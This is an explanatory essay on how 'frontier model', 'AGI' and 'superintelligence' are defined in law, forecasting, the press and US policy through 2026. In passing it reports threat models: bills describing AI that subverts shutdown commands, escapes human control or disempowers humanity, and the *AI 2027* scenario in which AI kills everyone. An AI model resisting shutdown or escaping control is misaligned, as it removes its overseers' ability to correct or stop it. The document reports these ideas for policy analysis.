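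Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so a capability test comes too late for rules about training. It can still work for rules about release. Capability tests are also unreliable, because a fixed set of questions captures only part of what a general-purpose model can do. Defining frontier models directly by risk, as Anderljung and colleagues did, would exclude capable models that are plainly safe, but according to *Legal Considerations*, risk is even harder to measure than capability.

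Another fix is to consider a company's size or spending. California's revenue test spares small firms the heaviest paperwork, and because it counts affiliates, a large company can't avoid that paperwork by setting up a small subsidiary. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers could train a very dangerous model and still have only the lighter duties. New York's original $100 million cost test would have covered that start-up, but falling computing prices would weaken a cost test. The final version of SB 1047 also required a cost of more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a model trained with well over 10²⁶ operations could fall below that threshold, and only a new statute could have changed the figure.

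Many proposals would leave the threshold to an agency that could update it, as the EU already does. Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms or hardware improve. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature can ignore them. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training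 and that outsiders can verify. Those instructions are sensible, but they will make it hard for the department to recommend anything except another compute threshold.

Agencies have struggled to keep this sort of definition up to date before. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years. An agency with power to change only the number of FLOP could also be left with an obsolete measure.

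A federal agency with broader powers would have legal trouble, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still give an agency clear authority to define "frontier model", but officials who go beyond that authority are now more likely to lose in court. A very broad grant would also let unelected officials decide which companies to regulate. Even a routine rule change can take several months to several years, while the compute needed for a given ability may fall to a third in one year.

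*Legal Considerations* also describes an approach borrowed from chemical regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on it is "new" and subject to special rules. Similarly, a model could count as frontier until regulators understood its abilities. This approach fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" better than the others do. But someone would have to decide when a model was well enough understood, and the paper acknowledges that a regulator would probably end up using a substitute measure or a formal procedure.

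### What the legal word means now

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is a broadly useful model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A regulator doesn't have to decide whether it is dangerous or still among the best. Grok 3 will remain a frontier model under these laws after far better models have replaced it, unless legislators change the definition. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had defined "frontier AI" by the possibility of severe danger. The state laws cover that danger under a separate term, "catastrophic risk", which companies must assess once a model's training compute brings them under the law.

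GPT-4 was not considered dangerous enough to count as frontier AI in the July paper. It also falls outside the state definition, since no model on the market in 2023 had passed 10²⁶, but its estimated compute puts it above the EU's line. The later, weaker model in the earlier comparison, which could help a novice make a biological weapon, is frontier AI in the July sense, but it counts under the state laws only if its developer used enough compute. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

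## AGI and AGI timelines in newspapers and government

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that they are trying to build AGI. The term has also appeared in multibillion-dollar contracts, an American defence act and a recommendation to Congress, although the people who put it there had no agreed test for it. State laws on frontier models do not require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

### From a warning to a book title

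The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on building machines molecule by molecule. He feared that countries with self-replicating factories, or with armies and industries that AI could run alone, would race to rearm and feel pressure to strike first. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military task. He thought that a computer matching human intelligence would probably surpass human ability, since it doesn't get tired and can be copied without each copy needing twenty years of education.

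Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who made the term popular, learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and Springer published the book under that title in 2005. Goertzel also explained in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) why he had not used the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about machines having minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of existing programs such as the chess champion Deep Blue.

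Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and said in a LessWrong interview the next year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Goertzel argued publicly against MIRI's belief that a powerful AI would probably destroy humanity. People eager to build the technology, as well as those who feared it, have therefore always used the term AGI.

### How "timelines" came to mean a forecast

In the AI-risk community, a person's "timelines" are a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, whereas an ordinary timeline shows events in order, mostly past ones. The word is usually plural even for a single forecast. AI Impacts' *AI timelines portal* defines the term as the time remaining until someone creates "advanced AI of some sort". LessWrong's 2020 page *AI Timelines* uses the phrase "AI timelines" for the whole discussion of when milestones, including a simulation of a mouse's intelligence,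 will arrive.

Luke Muehlhauser was already comparing "my AI timelines" with other people's in a report for Open Philanthropy that he last updated in July 2016. The best survey he could find was from 2014, when Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most cited living AI scientists when a machine would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser concluded that people knew very little, and his own 70% range ran from about 10 to 120 years. He noted that forecasters rarely defined the event, so they might have been predicting "radically different things".

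As an example of a proper definition, he suggested a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Anyone could change those numbers to suit their purpose. For example, someone worried about loss of control might care only about AI research, computer security and negotiation, whatever the cost.

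In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked for comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train a very powerful system, then projected when somebody could afford it. She forecast "transformative AI", which could make the world economy grow ten times faster, rather than AGI. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalled her results as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* pointed out that the supposedly informal draft ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. Timelines mattered to Open Philanthropy because a grant to train new researchers does little good if AI transforms the world before they graduate.

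The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have since changed. According to Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), "short timelines" meant perhaps 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and people with "long timelines" saw no sign of AGI within 30. Now many people who say they have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Wiblin (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Ord, wrote that Silicon Valley and the public "can’t get enough of ‘AGI timelines.’"

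### What counts as AGI

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including AGI. Some describe the system itself, while others describe how developers might build it, how it would affect society or what dangerous things it could do. The choice of definition matters especially in law, because courts often give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and a judge would have trouble finding one for "AGI".

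OpenAI alone has used several definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere it has written of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that could only give advice might meet that second definition. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the definition affected how long Microsoft could use the technology. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

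An accountant could apply that test, but a narrow product might pass it by selling extremely well, and a very general one might fail if competition kept its price down. In October 2025 the companies changed the terms so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, though the panel would still need to choose a definition.

Some researchers prefer to define AGI by degrees rather than by a single threshold. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale on which "competent" AGI does at least as well as half of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "expert" AGI does at least as well as 90% of them, and the top level outperforms everyone. They placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, with Bengio, Gary Marcus and others, scored models against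 a well-educated adult in ten areas such as memory and reasoning. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

Some definitions use criteria other than performance on a list of tasks. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn skills it was not trained on. In their book, Pennachin and Goertzel described AGI as a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions", though Gubrud had thought most of these unnecessary.

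### How much the definition moves the date

The table gives recent forecasts of what people loosely call the arrival of AGI. Each date is a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
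| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI that fully automates remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

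The two Metaculus questions give the fairest comparison, since about the same number of people answered each on the same site. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a form of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a much tougher Turing test and also direct a robot to assemble a model car. The tougher tests add about four years to the forecast. Some of the time in both forecasts may be for organising the tests rather than for progress in AI.

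The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI 18 years later than the second Metaculus date. The panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last one in which AI reaches human level. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2016 that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last job, it will probably be vastly superhuman at most of the others. But the panel's test isn't simply a harder version of the Metaculus one, because only the Metaculus test requires assembling a model car.

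The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. An expert who gave both answers would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and her median without the condition would be later. Metaculus attaches no such condition, so the gap between its date and the panel's is wider than it looks.

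Definitions can't explain all of these differences. Kokotajlo's description of AGI is about as demanding as the institute's, but his date is twenty years earlier. In 2023 he, Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question about when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Erdil's was about 40 years away, a wider gap than any in the table. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and a shared definition would not have settled that. Finding out how much of the 18-year difference comes from the wording would require asking the institute's panel the Metaculus question.

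A single date also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Kokotajlo thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's range is 3 to 100 years. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo explained his forecast to an intelligent policymaker, she would reply that he had no idea when AGI would arrive. That reply understates what the forecast says, but Ord thinks it's a better summary than "four years".

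### AGI in the newspapers

On 4 March 2025, *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast episode called *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said people from AI companies and government kept telling him that in two or three years, AI systems would be able to do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, but better. His guest, Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Joe Biden, said he didn't love the term "artificial general intelligence" but thought it would apply to AI systems within a couple of years. The episode's title thus presented a former official's forecast as something the government knew.

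A month later Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about an American company that automates its own AI research during 2027. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down and a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The *New York Times* covered it on the day it appeared. Ord writes that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median estimate a few years earlier, but had become an illustrative early date by the time Kokotajlo was writing the story. Many outlets nevertheless reported 2027 as a precise prediction.

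The press is partly to blame for people treating 2027 as a deadline, but the year is also in the title of *AI 2027*. In January 2026 a *Guardian* headline described Kokotajlo as delaying his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, which implied that he controlled the date. Ord worries that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will decide that the whole community has been proved wrong. He says academics may mean a median when they name a year, but most people think they can start complaining that year if nothing has happened.

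Other journalists mixed up the order of the milestones. An eWeek article on p(doom) described superintelligence as a stage that Altman "considers a precursor to AGI", although in the usual sense of the words AGI comes first. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* dealt with the confusion more carefully, and noted that some eminent computer scientists believe large language models have already achieved AGI.

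### A prize and a danger in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, published its annual recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part is closer to Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. A system only as good as people would meet the first part but not the second, so the definition leaves unclear which kind of system the programme should build.

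The commission used the term AGI in recommending an arms race of the kind Gubrud had warned about 27 years earlier, when he used the term. He had feared that rivals would all speed up because none would risk falling behind, and a programme designed to develop AGI first gives China that reason to speed up. The commission's supporters could reply that China will race in any case.

Scholars of war have since taken up the older worry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a series by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, first published by the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy forum, had addressed much the same readers. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two Democratic congressmen,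 Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with security experts to discuss what signs might warn of AGI and which precautions against misuse and loss of control would be worth taking whatever happened.

Congress has also written AGI into law, though only as a subject to study. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its tasks include analysing technologies that could lead to AGI, and planning how the department should assess, adopt and control systems more advanced than those it already has. The act could omit a test for what counts as AGI because nobody's legal duties depend on whether a particular system qualifies.

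In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Rivalry with China also drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, but reading it had not persuaded Vance that America should slow down.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

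OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he later posted that "we're now moving into the AGI era", whether one counted from this model, the last or the next. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers use, did not define AGI when he said it had arrived.

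Some reports kept Brockman's hedges and others dropped them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the model "meaningfully approximates" AGI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put "AGI Era" in quotation marks. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, was firmer than Brockman's "I think it might be".

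News articles also defined AGI differently. Singh's *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic* described it as AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level comparable to humans. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, a Greek article that relayed the *Financial Times*, described it as the point at which AI exceeds human abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks.

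The main evidence for the claim was ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with the standard software the organisers use to compare companies. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers call Astra meaningful progress but add that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's environments are closed and predictable, unlike most of life.

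ARC-AGI-3 belongs to Chollet's series, so it fits his definition of AGI better than OpenAI's. Another test, which covers real workplace tasks in 44 occupations, is closer to the wording of OpenAI's charter. Live Science reported that Astra, the model Brockman linked to AGI, ranked well below OpenAI's previous model on that test.

Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat". He offered a ten-point definition of AGI, of which he thought Astra met one or two points. *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), in the Mexican business magazine Expansión, also reported his argument that good results on particular tests don't demonstrate general ability. Marcus was right that a claim without a definition can't be checked. But he also said that Astra fell short of "conventional definitions", which implies more agreement than there is. In February, months before Astra, a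 piece in *Nature* had argued that existing models already counted as AGI.

Brockman told reporters that everyone defines AGI differently and that the idea is fuzzy, according to Reporter.gr. He now sees it more as a concept for OpenAI's mission. According to the same article, OpenAI had written clauses about AGI into its deals with Microsoft and Amazon. A vague definition is riskier in a contract than in a mission statement because it can lead to a lawsuit.

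### Is the word worth keeping?

Critics have long called AGI a marketing term. The blog New Savanna (2022) described the choice of the name in the 2000s as an attempt to "rebrand AI" to suit grander hopes. Goertzel's account partly supports this, because he wanted a book title that would cause less trouble than "Real AI". But Gubrud had nothing to sell, and marketing doesn't explain why people who want to stop AGI also use the word. The charge fits Huang better, since buyers may pay more for chips they associate with AGI.

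A comment below *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as regretting that the company had "chosen to double down on the term AGI". He found the term confusing because it stresses generality, while OpenAI wanted human-level competence. GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, was general, but nobody there felt comfortable calling it AGI.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term AGI was no longer useful. People coined it to distinguish future systems from narrow ones such as spam filters, and their different ideas of AGI didn't matter while it was far away. Now some systems meet one person's definition and fall far short of another's. In the same conversation, she wrote, one person may mean a chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine that works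 exactly like a brain. She would rather people named the milestone they care about, such as AI that does all AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

Ord defends the word AGI by comparing us to hikers who see a cloud on a mountain. They can't say exactly when they enter it, but it was still sensible to rope themselves together beforehand. He concedes that the idea is much less useful once they are in the cloud, and thinks it's debatable whether we already are. In his own forecast he replaces AGI with effects on the world, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable, which is close to what Toner recommends. A reader of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these milestones would be unclear too, since it's hard to tell when someone is permanently unemployable and not just out of work. Ord agreed, but knew of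 no sharper ones that would serve the same purpose.

Toner's advice is better for a legislature or a contract, because a milestone that someone has described, even vaguely, is easier to argue about than a term that everyone defines differently. AGI still works as shorthand among people who already agree on its meaning. For those who need a single word for something well beyond today's systems, Toner suggested "superintelligence", which she thought was still distant enough to refer to clearly. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of that word were already starting to appear.

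## Superintelligence: the term the US government adopted for all AI

The idea behind the word Toner suggested is about thirty years older than the term AGI. In a 1965 paper, the British statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*,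 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### From Bostrom to Meta

In his 2014 book, Bostrom also defined superintelligence by comparison with people, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't count, because it is better than people at only one thing. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, including one incompatible with human survival, and that the first to appear might become too powerful for anyone to stop.

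When AI companies began using the word publicly, they at first kept the warning attached to it. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed on OpenAI's website that an international body, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants, should oversee the most powerful projects. That July the company set up a team to work out how to control a superintelligence, promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured, and acknowledged that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. That year the EA Forum's guide for people who talk to officials warned that many officials would find the word weird. OpenAI dissolved its team in May 2024, and the following January Altman wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

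Mark Zuckerberg made the word sound friendlier. In June 2025 he gathered Meta's AI researchers in a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its owner well and help them reach their goals and become a better friend. He was describing a product that millions of people could each own, whereas Good and Bostrom had imagined an intellect that outmatched all of humanity. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

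### Bills and petitions to forbid it

Opponents of superintelligence also wanted a name for what they hoped to ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. By March 2026, a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), had quoted the statement among its reasons for acting.

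Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal had already defined "artificial superintelligence" in a bill in September 2025. The term covered AI that could pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, matched or exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escaped human control. The senators wanted officials to plan for superintelligence and wanted developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a government testing programme, but they didn't propose to ban it.

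Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defined it as either a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some researchers already think that existing models match people across a broad range of tasks. If a court agreed with them, the first definition would ban products that companies were already selling.

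The press release that announced the plan on 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described a somewhat different ban. It covered systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments, and also systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down. A fairly weak model might have that last ability. According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities.

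The two men had raised the threshold for superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. According to the release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, artificial superintelligence is AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only equals people would no longer meet the first test. But it still isn't clear which people the sponsors had in mind. A system might exceed the average adult in most domains long before it exceeded the best specialist in any of them. Bostrom had avoided this problem in the 1990s by naming "the best human brains".

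Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it. Casar told reporters that the bill targeted recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Good described that process in 1965.

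Some employees of the companies Sanders wanted to restrain supported him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

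### What the order requires

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would stop using the word "artificial" for this technology. He said it "makes intelligence fake", and that "super intelligence" sounded better and was more accurate. He had already run a poll on X that also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

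A week later he signed the order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). He told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers. He also made it government policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. The order applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and covers only non-statutory documents "within the executive branch". Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. Arnold & Porter point out that the order places no duty on private companies and contains no penalties.

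Trump justified the new term by pointing to the technology's achievements. He wrote that American scientists named the field seventy years ago and that today's systems far exceed what those scientists envisioned. He said these systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" because they amplify human ingenuity, and that the government's language should reflect "limitless opportunities". The order does not describe a system that surpasses people. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House also objected in its accompanying fact sheet that "artificial intelligence" implied simply imitating or automating human intelligence.

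Hindustan Times described the new name as an attempt to change the public's increasingly negative view of AI, which many Americans blamed for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The newspaper cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order uses "Super Intelligence" in two senses. In the purpose section, Trump described "today's frontier systems" and their extraordinary powers. In the definitions section, he gave the term the broad meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the powers described in the purpose section, and to advise on whether it should modify or replace the existing one.

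If Congress replaced the present definition of AI with one that covered only systems able to amplify human ingenuity across many fields, a simple program that ranks job applicants might fall outside every federal law that relies on the old definition. If Congress kept the broad definition and changed only the name, the laws would cover the same programs as before. Mondaq also raises the possibility that the White House could use the proposal to seek limits on state AI laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois would still use the term "artificial intelligence".

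The 60 days ended on 28 November. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and no news of one seems to have appeared by early December.

### What the agencies did

Space.com obtained NASA's internal plan for the change and described it in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Staff had to start using "super intelligence" immediately in new presentations, exhibits and interviews, and they could not ease the public into it with phrases such as "formerly known as AI". "Generative AI" became "generative SI", but staff could still write "machine learning", "large language models" and "chatbot". The rules also applied to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA.

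NASA's plan had four stages, from 9 October to 23 December, according to UA.News' *NASA replaces AI with superintelligence under Trump order* (2026). The third stage included changing the web address of Ask Sage, an AI platform that several federal agencies use. NASA's planners labelled this "a breaking change", which in software means that connected programs could stop working until somebody updated them.

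Some NASA employees objected to the meaning of the new term as well as to the work. In a recorded meeting, one said of super intelligence and artificial intelligence that "they both are already separate things", and thought science communicators had a responsibility to warn that the change would confuse people. Another complained that colleagues were calling AI "the technology that must not be named".

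Other agencies were less consistent. By early November, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was asking companies for "SI-powered" surveillance in detention centres, and the National Institutes of Health had put up banners telling visitors to its websites that they might see both the old and new terms. The banners are helpful but seem to conflict with the policy of not acknowledging the old term. The day after the order, the Pentagon announced a new project using the old term. The Department of Health and Human Services' recent press releases did not reflect the change. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word in a press release, which is Bostrom's spelling rather than the president's. All these examples come from Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting.

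A month later, the Energy, Labor and Homeland Security departments had rewritten their websites, though traces of the old name remained, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in *The Atlantic*. It also repeats another Russian outlet's report that the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the office of super intelligence, but that claim comes through a long chain of retelling. Trump sometimes forgot the new term, and said "AI" in an October interview.

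### The accord of the same day

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as signers, but Arnold & Porter's account and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) both count six companies.

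The companies promised four layers of checks on their models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company that confirms the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls independently.
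4. A committee of independent board directors who receive reports from all of these people.

The accord is voluntary. It says that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, and that every company "training and deploying frontier models" should follow them. The RedState writer, who had spent thirty years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noticed that the accord contained no standards for an auditor to apply. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended, even if they were intended to do very little.

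This page uses three of the AI-risk community's terms, and its use of "Super Intelligence" is the least specific. Because that name covers every AI system, the drafters needed another word for the powerful ones and chose "frontier". Trump likewise called them "frontier systems" in his order.

Less than a week later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported charter also covers whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. These are sensible questions, but they concern existing systems rather than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

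### One sentence, two bans

The ban bill's sponsors summarized it as "No person or entity may develop or deploy Artificial Superintelligence". In Bostrom's sense of the term, this would ban a machine that nobody has built. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their chatbots unless the bill's separate pause on advanced AI stopped them, and the ban would not affect most software companies.

If "superintelligence" is defined as it is in the order, the same sentence would forbid every AI system in the country. Streaming services would have to remove programs that recommend films, and email companies would have to switch off their spam filters. NASA could not send a rover that steers itself. The government would also have to close America.gov, the portal that Trump unveiled on the day he signed the order, because it answers questions with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A student who built a spam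 filter for a school project could face up to 20 years in prison.

No court would read the bill this way, because the bill has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence" and the order doesn't alter statutes. But the table shows how far apart the definitions are by applying them to a program that recommends films, a hypothetical model that equals a typical adult at most intellectual tasks, and a hypothetical model that far exceeds the best specialists at nearly everything.

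| Definition | Film recommender | Equal to a typical adult | Far beyond the best specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | No | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | No | Only if it also works on its own and might escape control | Same conditions |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, early September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as introduced | No | No, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity | Yes |
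| Trump's order, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The confusion matters more in debate than in court. The order requires "SI" for AI in general in policy documents, so an official summarising the ban bill in one might write that it would pause advanced super intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. The two terms differ only by a space, which is lost when they are read aloud, and the Federal Trade Commission has already written the general term without it.

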